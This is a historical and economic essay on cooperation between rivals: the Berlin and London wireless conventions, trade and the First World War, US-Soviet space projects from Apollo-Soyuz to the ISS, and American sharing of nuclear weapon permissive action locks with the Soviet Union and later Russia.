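### The Berlin conferences of 1903 and 1906

Germany invited eight other governments to Berlin in August 1903. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the German delegate attacked Marconi's practices and warned of a "war of all against all" on the airwaves. Seven delegations agreed that coastal stations should accept telegrams from ships whatever system the ships used, a principle that threatened the core of Marconi's business. They also agreed that distress calls should have priority.

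The final protocol, which appears in Howeth (1963), *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, includes a general reservation from Britain and several objections from Italy, which had promised Marconi to keep his installations secret. Italy had also agreed to use only Marconi's equipment for commercial traffic for 14 years in return for free use of his patents. During the talks, Britain suggested compensating companies that already had a network, for example through a higher charge on messages from ships with another system, but the protocol did not include this side-payment.

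Britain changed its position before the second conference, which brought 26 countries to Berlin in October 1906. It now accepted the duty to exchange messages between ship and shore, provided that governments could exempt some of their stations. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, gives the American account of the bargaining. Britain got the vote on the central article postponed. The Americans feared that amendments would make the article ineffective in the meantime, and declared that they would not consider the convention without it. They answered the technical objection by pointing out that the US Navy had been running eight different wireless systems together for three years.

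The article passed unchanged. A final protocol then let any government exempt particular stations from it if that government opened other stations nearby to everyone. Seventeen governments, including Germany and the United States, formally gave up this right.

A harder fight followed over messages between ships. The American delegation at first stood alone, and the chief British delegate promised to "fight us tooth and nail". Britain offered to accept the duty to exchange them where life or property was at risk. The Americans refused to compromise and won almost unanimously, which left Britain unable to sign without breaking its agreements with Marconi. The conference solved this by moving the ship-to-ship rule into a separate agreement, so Britain and Italy could sign the main convention. It took effect in July 1908, and any member could leave with a year's notice.

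### Why Britain agreed

Parliament debated the convention in July 1907 (Hansard, 1907). Sir Edward Sassoon said that Britain owned more wireless stations than the rest of the world put together, and complained that it was "bartering a national asset for a mess of pottage". Stephen Gwynn, an Irish member, objected that the rules confined commercial traffic to two wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres. If three ships called at once, at least two would share a wavelength and interfere with each other. He also thought that common standards would freeze the technology at an inferior stage. Gwynn expected systems to connect eventually, but through the "mutual interests of competing organisations".

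Richard Haldane, the war minister, replied that the company had already given its consent. Marconi's shore stations needed the Post Office to carry their messages on to London. The Post Office had used this to get a clause into the company's 1904 licence that required it to accept messages from other systems if Britain joined an international convention. Marconi kept his patents. The Admiralty, the army and Lloyd's all supported the treaty, and the House rejected Sassoon's motion.

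The Admiralty had its own reasons to support the convention, which reserved a band of wavelengths for naval use and exempted military stations from nearly all its obligations. It was also expected to bring more wireless stations to British territory and more sets to British merchant ships, which the navy could take over in an emergency. Sassoon asked how much of its lead Britain would give up to Germany, while Haldane asked whether Britain's ships and navy would be better off. Grieco's formula for relative gains would predict trouble here, but the British government put little weight on the difference in gains. The German gain went to a private competitor, and Britain kept the naval wavelengths and military exemptions it wanted for war.

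### The patent peace and the London convention

The two companies then settled their own quarrel. In January 1911 they combined their services on German merchant ships in a new company with Marconi among its directors. According to *Wireless Rivalry Ends* (1911), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, the new company would run 150 ship stations. The talks also led to a worldwide exchange of patents on equal terms, which ended the patent dispute by 1912. In an anniversary volume, Telefunken (1928) wrote that Marconi gave up German shipping after a long and stubborn fight, and that Telefunken soon held the same share as Marconi in the Brussels company that ran wireless on the ships of most other European countries.

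The next wireless conference opened in London on 4 June 1912, seven weeks after the *Titanic* sank. It had been scheduled before the disaster, but The Marconigraph's *The International Conference* (1912) reported that the debate about wireless and accidents at sea had raised public interest. The convention signed on 5 July put the duty of ships to exchange messages, whatever wireless system they used, into its main text. The disaster gets too much credit for this, because open exchange between systems had been under discussion since 1903 and most governments had accepted it in 1906. Italy could take part because Marconi had loosened its contract with the country in 1911. Incompatible equipment did not doom the *Titanic*, which carried Marconi sets and reached several ships by wireless. The *Californian*, which was much closer than the ship that came to the rescue, had a single wireless operator,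 and he was asleep. The disaster showed the need for regular watches, and the new regulations set hours of service for ships.

### Who gained from compulsory interconnection

Shipowners, passengers and crews gained most directly, since shipowners could now choose equipment on its merits and their ships could still reach any public station. Telefunken gained a market that had been closed to it, though its success also came from having a good product. *The beginnings of radio communication in Germany, 1897-1918* describes the system Telefunken developed between 1905 and 1908 as an efficient military technology. Marconi lost the power to exclude rivals but kept its patents and gained access to Telefunken's.

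This was a negotiated gain, because it rested on a treaty. Gwynn argued that the market would have produced the same result without one, and the 1911 deal fits his prediction. But the deal came after the convention had taken away Marconi's main weapon against Telefunken, so it can't show what the companies would have done without the treaty. Compliance was also easy to check. A ship knew at once which station had refused its message, so governments did not need inspectors or access to each other's secrets.

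The settlement between Marconi and Telefunken was less clearly good for everyone else. The two firms renewed their patent exchange in 1919, and one French and one American company had joined by 1921. Telefunken claimed that freedom from patent disputes sped up technical progress, which was probably true for these four companies. But a newcomer without patents to trade faced a group that owned most of the patents in the field.

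Brunnermeier and colleagues compare this episode to the rivalry between the United States and China, seeing in both a rising autocracy that uses state support to challenge an established free-market democracy. In their account, Germany broke the British monopoly through international conferences, and the United States should likewise compete over technical standards by working with its allies instead of relying on tariffs. The conferences mattered, but the comparison gives Germany too much credit. According to Tower's dispatch, the American delegation led, with strong German support, and Haldane's account shows that the British government had been preparing to give way since 1904. Germany succeeded because other powers wanted an open system for their own reasons.

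### Where the agreement stopped

The convention covered public messages at sea but did not limit competition for wireless networks on land. In 1908 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told colleagues that Marconi was planning a global monopoly, though Tworek finds that he had no specific evidence. When reports of a British chain of stations around the empire reached Berlin in 1911, Telefunken drew the supposed British routes on a map, added a German counter-route, and asked for subsidies. But the British government was quarrelling with Marconi over the plan and had cancelled the contract by 1913. By 1914 Germany had working towers in its main African colonies, in the Chinese port of Qingdao and on several Pacific islands, and Telefunken had built two more on the American east coast.

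The war ended this cooperation within days. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and Allied troops seized or destroyed its colonial wireless stations. Germany had to rely more on radio, which British codebreakers could intercept and read. German submarines later cut every cable from Britain except those across the Atlantic. The rule that had opened the airwaves to all ships was not designed to protect communications in a war, and it did not protect either side's links.

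### Did trade make war less likely?

Governments went to war in 1914 even though many people thought that commerce had made a great war irrational. Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a conqueror could no longer profit from defeating a country with which its own banks and factories were so closely linked. The war confirmed his claim, with enormous losses on both sides.

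Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, show how trade could make war more likely. Their model has an industrial leader and a follower that is catching up. In each period they bargain or fight over a prize, such as disputed territory. The winner of a war keeps all future prizes, but the fighting destroys part of their value. Neither country can make a binding promise about how it will share later prizes. Without a blockade, the leader may attack while it still has the advantage, because the follower will grow stronger and could then demand a larger share.

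The picture changes if the follower needs imported raw materials and the leader's navy can cut them off. The follower must then plan an army that its own materials can supply. Its chance of winning a war becomes:

q = √[(x ÷ S) × (y<sub>F</sub> ÷ y<sub>L</sub>)]

Here x is the follower's home supply of raw materials, S is the value of the prize after wartime destruction, and y<sub>F</sub> ÷ y<sub>L</sub> is the size of the follower's industry relative to the leader's. Suppose the follower's industry gains 20 per cent on the leader's while its home supply of materials falls by 30 per cent relative to the prize. The product of the two ratios falls to 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, of its earlier value, and the square root of the product falls to about 0.92 of its earlier value. A follower that had a 40 per cent chance of winning would then have about a 37 per cent chance, even though its economy is growing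 faster.

If the follower's military odds are declining steeply enough, it may attack at once, because the leader can offer it everything in dispute today but can't guarantee it a share later. Growing dependence can also push the follower towards war when its military odds are stable, because a later blockade would hurt its consumers more than an earlier one.

Germany had some features of the follower in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model. The historian Avner Offer, whom they cite, estimated that 74 per cent of German food and raw-material imports came by sea. Bonfatti and O'Rourke use the model to interpret the naval race and Britain's entry into the war, but not to explain the outbreak of war in 1914, which they trace to the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. They think the model fits Japan's attack on the Western powers in 1941 much better. In the model, a leader has no reason to give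 up its power to blockade a follower that is catching up fast, since it would lose its best protection against a stronger rival. This helps explain why no British government would trade away naval superiority, and why Britain could not accept German control of France's Atlantic ports.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for this case. It treats each country as one rational decision-maker, but the German chancellor and navy pursued different policies. It also has only two players, but Germany was a follower relative to Britain and a leader relative to Russia, whose growing army worried German generals. Germany's position toward Russia resembles the older story, in which a leader attacks before its rival catches up. Bonfatti and O'Rourke also accept that wars between leading powers are too rare for statistical tests, so they rely on historical cases chosen for illustration.

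Dale Copeland, a political scientist, made a similar argument in 1996. In his view, a country that depends on trade becomes dangerous when it expects that trade to shrink, so the same level of imports can encourage peace or war depending on its expectations. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defended the older view that trade promotes peace in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They pointed out that the war began among less integrated states in eastern Europe, and that the closely linked western powers had settled their earlier crises. This is a fair account of where the fighting started, but it doesn't explain why Britain declared war on Germany, its second-largest export market, a week after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia.

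Trade had given some people on both sides a strong interest in peace, including the shipping magnate and the banker who arranged the naval talks of 1912. It had also given the British state information it could use as a weapon against Germany. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, who draw on the historian Nicholas Lambert, British planners used information from trade finance and marine insurance, in which London led the world, to identify the raw materials Germany could not do without.

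## The US-Soviet space race, from Sputnik to the International Space Station

Before 1914, Britain and Germany gained from each other mainly through trade. The United States and the Soviet Union sold each other little during the Cold War and almost nothing for spaceflight, so they could share gains in space only through published knowledge or agreements. From 1957 they raced into orbit and then to the Moon. They also negotiated over cooperation throughout those years, but achieved little at first. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia built the International Space Station, which they still run with several partners.

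### Sputnik, Apollo and the Soviet Moon rocket

Both countries had planned a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a shared research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union launched the first one, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957, after telling other participants almost nothing about it. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, so the launch both embarrassed and frightened Americans. Congress created the civilian space agency NASA in 1958. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later President John F. Kennedy called on the United States to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

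According to Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending. By 1965 the agency employed 34,300 people and its contractors another 376,700. The Apollo programme, which landed the first astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, cost about $25 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

The Soviet government did not approve a crewed Moon landing until August 1964, and it divided the work between rival design bureaus. Its giant N1 rocket failed on all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985), a study for Congress, concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the other hardware it needed and that the rocket's failures blocked the mission.

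The race also led to deaths. A fire in a pure-oxygen cabin killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and Vladimir Komarov died that April when the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft crashed. Secrecy made engineers in both countries repeat the same basic research. This duplication was not entirely wasteful, though, because neither government would have spent nearly as much without the contest.

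### What NASA's spending returned

Politicians who call for new "moonshots" often assume that Apollo's inventions spread through the economy and made it grow faster. The economists Kantor and Whalley tested this for manufacturing in large American urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at the work, and those firms might have grown anyway. So instead of relying on NASA's choices, they used CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies spaceflight required. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties already had the skills. They then compared the growth of those industries, before and after the race began, with the growth of industries that lacked the skills.

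Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 per cent. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more without becoming much more productive. The effects were not much larger around 1990 than in the 1960s.

The study also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. The 2023 draft put it at about 1.6, close to the 1.8 it took as typical of other spending. By those figures, a dollar for NASA raised local output about as much as any other federal dollar. The published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), put the multiplier at about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares that with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. By that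 comparison, a dollar for NASA raised output about half as much or less. The size of the revision is a reason not to rely on either estimate, but neither version found the large spillovers claimed in popular accounts.

This method would miss some spillovers. The draft calls its estimates lower bounds because they leave out universities, NASA's own research centres, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. Comparing counties also can't detect a benefit that reaches every county equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) found that non-defence research funding raised productivity in the long run, with returns of 140 to 210 per cent. That estimate is an average across several agencies and includes medical and basic research. Kantor thinks Apollo mostly combined and sped up existing ideas, so the average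 return on government research could be high while Apollo's was low.

Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia found that towns the Soviet state built for space and military research are more productive and innovative today. Those towns benefited, but that doesn't establish that the Soviet economy as a whole gained from the race.

### Thin exchanges and an offer to go together

In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed reserving space for peaceful use. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, replied that this had to be part of a wider disarmament deal that also closed foreign military bases. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia, while Soviet forces relied on long-range missiles that travelled through space. A ban on missiles alone would therefore have weakened the Soviet Union more than the United States.

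Talks became easier after the astronaut John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, congratulated Kennedy and suggested that the US and the Soviet Union pool their efforts. In June, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on three projects. The two countries would exchange weather satellite data, map the Earth's magnetic field with coordinated satellites, and bounce radio signals off an American balloon satellite called Echo II. Each side would use its own equipment, so neither had to show the other its rockets.

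The agreement delivered little of what the two sides had negotiated, and the Office of Technology Assessment describes the results as disappointing. Soviet weather data arrived late and in poorer quality than the Americans expected, and the two sides exchanged no satellite data on the magnetic field. The Soviets received signals by way of Echo II but declined to transmit any. A joint study of space medicine did not appear until 1975, largely because Soviet replies took up to two years. The Office blames Soviet secrecy and weak data processing.

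Kennedy made a much bigger offer at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, when he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon and asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition." That summer, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell had returned from Moscow and reported that the Soviet Academy had postponed its own crewed landing. In a memo two days before the speech, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy treated cooperation and competition as alternatives, writing that if the two countries cooperated, "the pressure comes off" the American deadline.

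Moscow gave no official reply, and Soviet newspapers almost ignored the speech. Three days before it, Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight in Houston, had told the National Rocket Club that he trembled at the thought of joining two countries' equipment. On the day of the speech he added that joining equipment was very difficult even when American contractors built all the parts. In December, after Kennedy's death, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent, and it repeated this condition for three years. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had been coming round to the idea, but this rests on his recollection. The Soviet Union had not yet approved its own landing programme, so a joint flight might have saved it the cost of the N1, but it would also have required Soviet engineers to show Americans rockets that the military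 used.

### Rules for space, 1967-1968

The two governments found it easier to agree on rules than on joint projects. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to put nuclear weapons in orbit, claim territory on the Moon or build military bases there. It does not restrict long-range missiles, the issue that had kept Eisenhower and Bulganin from reaching an agreement. It allows members to visit one another's stations on the Moon but does not provide for inspecting satellites. Neither side gave up much, because bombs in orbit were harder to control and less accurate than missiles on the ground. Both gained protection against an expensive race that neither wanted, although the Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that flew part of an orbit and said the treaty allowed it.

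The Rescue Agreement of 1968 requires its members to help astronauts who come down in distress and to return them and their spacecraft. Khrushchev had proposed this in his letters to Kennedy in 1962. The agreement required little of its members and helped protect their own astronauts, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure where a damaged capsule would land.

The 1967 treaty has held for almost sixty years, but it is under strain. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

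### Making two spacecraft fit together

NASA proposed a joint flight again in 1970, and this time Moscow was interested. The Space Review describes the joint mission as the most visible symbol of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s. The first plan was for an Apollo spacecraft to visit a Soviet Salyut space station. In April 1972 the Soviet side replaced the station with a Soyuz, citing the cost of adding a second docking port. According to a NASA chronology, an American official guessed at another reason, that the Soviets would not commit a station because the United States had none for a Soviet crew to visit later. President Richard Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin signed the agreement in Moscow that May.

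The engineers' main task was to design a new docking mechanism. Existing spacecraft docked by fitting a probe on one ship into a cone on the other, so two ships with probes could not join. The new mechanism had to be the same on both sides, so that either ship could take the active role in docking and could one day rescue the other. NASA's design used a ring with four guide fingers and hydraulic shock absorbers. Ezell and Ezell (1978) recount in *The Partnership* that Caldwell Johnson of NASA took films and a model to Moscow in November 1971, prepared to argue for the design, and found that the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov had been developing a variation of it since 1970. Syromyatnikov's version had three fingers, and both sides adopted that number.

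They then set down the dimensions in four sheets of drawings, the first that Soviet and American engineers had made together. The drawings specified only the parts that had to meet, and each country designed and built its own mechanism to fit, as Swan describes in *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System*. This limited how much either side had to reveal. Jenks adds in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew their design also had to serve political goals.

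The difference in cabin air was harder to solve. Apollo flew with pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at 760. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles when the pressure drops. He could have avoided this by breathing pure oxygen for hours beforehand, but that would have used up much of the visit.

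Apollo and Soyuz could not use the same cabin air. Apollo could not operate above 325 millimetres of mercury, and for fire safety Soyuz could not have more than 40 per cent oxygen. Ordinary air supplies oxygen at about 160 millimetres, which would be 49 per cent of the pressure in a 325-millimetre cabin. The Soviet side offered to lower Soyuz's pressure to about 530 millimetres while the ships were docked and raise its oxygen to about 30 per cent, which kept the oxygen pressure at about 160 millimetres. The pressure of nitrogen fell from about 2.3 times Apollo's total cabin pressure to about 1.4 times, which made moving into Apollo much safer. The crews passed through a docking module, an airlock that the Americans built.

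Joint working groups met in Houston and Moscow over three years. Pete Frank, who led the American side of one group in July 1972, noted that "translations cannot be trusted" and that Russian took about twice as long to say as English. His colleagues found diagrams more useful than words. NASA had assumed that Soviet spacecraft carried pressurised gas, and learned that they never had when its engineers met the people who built them.

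### What each side feared giving away

Soviet officials were most protective of their rockets and launch sites, which the military also used. Time's *Appointment in Space* reported in 1975 that the Soviets flew the American astronauts to and from the Baikonur launch centre at night to limit what they saw, although American satellites had already photographed the site in detail.

American critics worried about technology and safety. Senator William Proxmire thought the flight exposed astronauts to undue risk for little return, and urged NASA to wait until a Soviet crew already on a Salyut station had come home. NASA refused. Carl Duckett of the CIA told Proxmire's committee that the United States would gain very little technically and that any real benefit would have to be political. He expected Soviet gains to be fairly small too, because much information about Apollo was already public.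 According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), he thought the Soviets would benefit mainly from seeing more efficient American training.

Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975. The mission cost the United States about $250 million and was not repeated. In 1980 it looked like an expensive symbolic gesture, and the planned rescue service had never begun because Apollo spacecraft no longer flew. But twenty years after the mission, the Space Shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a later version of Syromyatnikov's docking mechanism, and it later used the same family of designs at the International Space Station. The agreement had produced a shared engineering standard and people who knew how to work with the other side, but both were of little use until the politics changed.

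### The satellites that listen for distress calls

Cospas-Sarsat is the clearest negotiated gain of the period. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed in November 1979 to put receivers for emergency beacons on their satellites. When a ship, an aircraft or a hiker in trouble switches on a beacon, a passing satellite picks up the signal. The signal's frequency shifts as the satellite approaches and moves away, and ground stations use the shift to calculate the beacon's location. With few satellites in low orbit, hours could go by before one passed over a beacon, so each country's satellites shortened the wait for everybody.

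The system contributed to its first rescue on 10 September 1982. Cospas-Sarsat (2026) reports that it has since helped rescue at least 67,000 people in more than 21,000 incidents, including 3,211 people in 2024, the latest year with full figures. The American weather and ocean agency gives a lower world total of over 64,000, and counts 11,375 people rescued in the United States (NOAA (2026), to 18 September). Both totals overstate the number of lives the agreement saved, because searchers would have found some of these people anyway, and the United States and its allies could have built a smaller system without the Soviet Union. Including Moscow added coverage and speed, particularly in the early years, when there were few satellites.

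Receivers for distress signals also reveal little about a country's rockets or military satellites, which helps explain why the system did much better than the exchanges of 1962. Both countries had ships at sea, and either could tell whether the other was passing on alerts.

### Mir and the International Space Station

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had a working space station, Mir, and years of experience with long flights but little money, while the United States had money and the Space Shuttle. In the Shuttle-Mir programme, which NASA treats as the first phase of the International Space Station, American shuttles made eleven flights between 1994 and 1998, and seven American astronauts lived aboard Mir. NASA paid Russia about $400 million and learned how people and equipment cope with months in orbit, including through a fire and a collision in 1997. Russia kept its space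 programme running, and both governments wanted its engineers to work there rather than for countries building missiles.

The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to merge their plans for a new station. That June the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the American project, so without Russia the United States might have had no station. Under conditions set by the United States, Russia agreed to follow international limits on missile exports and cut back a sale of rocket engine technology to India. In return, it received access to commercial launch contracts and a place in the project. These benefits resemble the side-payments that Grieco recorded, except that they went to a recent enemy.

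The first part of the station reached orbit in November 1998, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. Russian modules and supply ships have done much to keep it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the electricity for the Russian side, so neither country could easily run the station alone. This dependence was sometimes costly. NASA had to buy seats on Soyuz from the last shuttle flight in 2011 until an American company began carrying crews in 2020. But the station is a negotiated gain, because both countries have a laboratory that neither would probably have built and maintained by itself.

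### Did space cooperation improve relations?

Relations between Washington and Moscow mostly improved before their joint space projects began. This weakens the claim, often made by supporters of joint missions, that working together in space makes rivals friendlier.

| Project | Date | Relations at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dryden-Blagonravov exchanges | June 1962 | After the Berlin crisis, before the Cuban one | Announcement delayed by Cuba; thin results |
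| Kennedy's Moon offer | September 1963 | Thaw after a treaty limiting nuclear tests | No Soviet acceptance |
| Outer Space Treaty and Rescue Agreement | 1967-1968 | War in Vietnam | Both still in force |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Agreed 1972, flown 1975 | Détente | No second flight |
| Cospas-Sarsat | Agreed November 1979 | A month before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Worked through the 1980s and since |
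| General space agreement of 1972 | Lapsed 1982 | After martial law in Poland | New agreement in 1987 |
| Shuttle-Mir and the Space Station | From the early 1990s | After the Soviet collapse | Continued through the war in Ukraine |

Apollo-Soyuz followed the 1972 summit, and détente deteriorated in the years after the flight. The International Space Station followed the end of the Soviet Union. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, had seen the same pattern in the International Geophysical Year, when scientists built bridges across political chasms but "the bridges had no effect on the chasms".

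Small technical projects between the US and the Soviet Union survived the worsening relations of the late 1970s and 1980s, but high-profile ones needed a political thaw. Cospas-Sarsat continued, and American experiments flew on Soviet biological satellites in 1983 and 1985. However, The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* recounts that the Reagan administration let the general agreement on space cooperation lapse in 1982, and that plans for a shuttle to visit a Salyut station had already been dropped. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified records, argues that space cooperation seemed untouched by the worsening relations and continued even after the invasion of Afghanistan, but this is true only of the smaller projects.

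The war in Ukraine tested whether a bad relationship would destroy a joint project. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the head of the Russian space agency threatened to leave the International Space Station, and Europe ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia. In July 2022, however, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, and the flights went ahead that autumn. Russia and the United States each needed the other's equipment to keep its own crew safe, even though the station had not made them friends or prevented the war.

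### The 2011 law and China

China never joined the station. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese companies unless a law specifically allows it. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the committee that funded NASA, wrote the ban out of concern about espionage and human rights, and Congress has renewed it in later spending laws. A later exception allows an activity if NASA certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that it won't pass on sensitive technology or involve officials the United States has linked to human rights abuses. The ban is much broader than the one Congress passed in 1963, which applied only to a joint Moon landing.

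In 1992, China approved a plan that included a space station, so the law can't have caused its decision to build its own station, Tiangong, as people sometimes claim it did. The law did remove most chances of linking the two programmes. China completed Tiangong in 2022.

Limited contacts continued under the exception and through universities. NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft in 2021 to avoid a collision, and in 2025 China lent Moon samples to researchers at two American universities. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and networks. A month later a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, warned NASA of a possible satellite collision and offered to move its own satellite.

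The clearest working link between the United States and China in space in 2026 is the old rescue system, Cospas-Sarsat, which the 2011 law does not block because the system has many members. China signed a declaration of cooperation with Cospas-Sarsat in November 2022, and six of its BeiDou navigation satellites now carry receivers for distress signals, as do American, Russian and European satellites. The two countries are rivals again on the Moon, where China plans to land a crew by 2030 and the United States is trying to return before then.

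## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology with a rival, 1961-2007

The Apollo-Soyuz engineers could agree on a docking ring without sharing their rocket technology. Nuclear weapon safety devices are harder to share without revealing the weapon's design, because the best ones sit deep inside it. The United States still passed the idea of one such device to the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1963, soon after the two countries nearly went to war over Cuba, and it exchanged warhead safety methods with Russia after the Cold War. It refused similar help to China and Pakistan, although its relations with both were far better than its relations with Moscow had been in 1962.

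### A lock that both sides want closed

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had a prototype by 1961. At the time, the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, and allied forces partly controlled some of them. Records published by the National Security Archive show that American officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or a psychotic soldier might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there was a plan to lock them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

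The earliest locks were simple combination locks with three numbers. Some later ones had five, so that two people could each hold part of the sequence. The most advanced type takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts. Its designers buried parts of the lock inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass it without ruining the bomb. A modern lock is therefore hard to explain to a foreign engineer without also describing the warhead.

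A state has good reason to want its enemy to have such locks. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders, and Washington might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorized. The Soviet leadership also had reasons to keep its officers from firing without permission. Because each state benefits from locking its own weapons whether or not its rival does the same, this problem is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and a state that shares the technology does not need inspectors to check that its rival uses it.

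American military commanders were less keen on the locks, because they worried that one might fail or that the code might not arrive in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid that problem. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, a government can install locks and still get little protection from them.

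### How the idea reached Moscow

The Kennedy administration shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union, but no device or blueprint. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. The idea also spread through a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists who discuss the risk of war across political divides, and through a briefing in Chicago. Soviet engineers could work out the rest once they knew that a coded switch could block a weapon's firing circuit and that the Americans thought it was worth some loss of readiness.

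It is less clear what the Soviet Union did with the idea. Washington made another offer in 1971, and the Soviet Union developed a similar system. When the country broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because Moscow controlled the locks and command system the weapons depended on. The Soviet leadership might well have adopted central locks without American help, which at most sped up the process.

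This was a shared gain, whatever its size. It was also an unusual spillover, because Washington wanted the knowledge to spread. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the case as a precedent for AI.

### Why some locks are easier to share

The United States rarely shared nuclear safety devices, even though doing so seems clearly in a state's interest. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that sharing depends on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple device by explaining the concept, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, as the German dye processes did, and engineers from two rival countries will only work together closely enough to pass that knowledge on if they trust each other. The donor has to believe that the other side won't use the meetings to learn about warhead design, and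 the recipient has to believe that the donor isn't spying or planting a flaw. In Ding's account, laboratories build this trust through years of contact.

Ding tests the argument on four American decisions:

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Contact between weapons laboratories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961-63 | Simple | Very little | United States passed on the concept |
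| China | 1990-99 | Complex | Visits, then a narrow programme | United States refused to share PALs |
| Pakistan | 1998-2003 | Complex | Very little | United States refused to share PALs |
| Russia | 1994-2007 | Complex | Regular, from 1992 | The two exchanged warhead safety methods |

Contact with Russia's weapons laboratories began in 1992, when their scientists and those of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, started visiting each other. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, led the American side. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes Russian laboratories that were short of money and demoralised by the Soviet collapse. The Americans wanted to keep Russia's weapons and materials from being lost or stolen. They started with basic science and moved on to more sensitive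 subjects as the scientists got to know each other. A December 1994 agreement then let the two governments exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

The two sides also worked as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had much to learn from the other about building a basic bomb.

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get one and considered offering PALs, locks that prevent unauthorized use, but concluded that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training, and Pakistan is believed to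 have built its own locks.

### The Chinese requests

China's case lasted longer, and contact between the laboratories came closer to producing the trust Ding describes. In July 1978 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos. Its members included Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had worked with a Los Alamos theorist in Copenhagen in the 1960s. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang also had close ties to the country's weapons programme.

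In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, head of Los Alamos until 1979, to become the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site in north-western China. Agnew walked through the tunnels, told his hosts that he was interested in geology, and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. The Chinese asked for help with PALs, and Agnew passed the request on to Washington. Officials of the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

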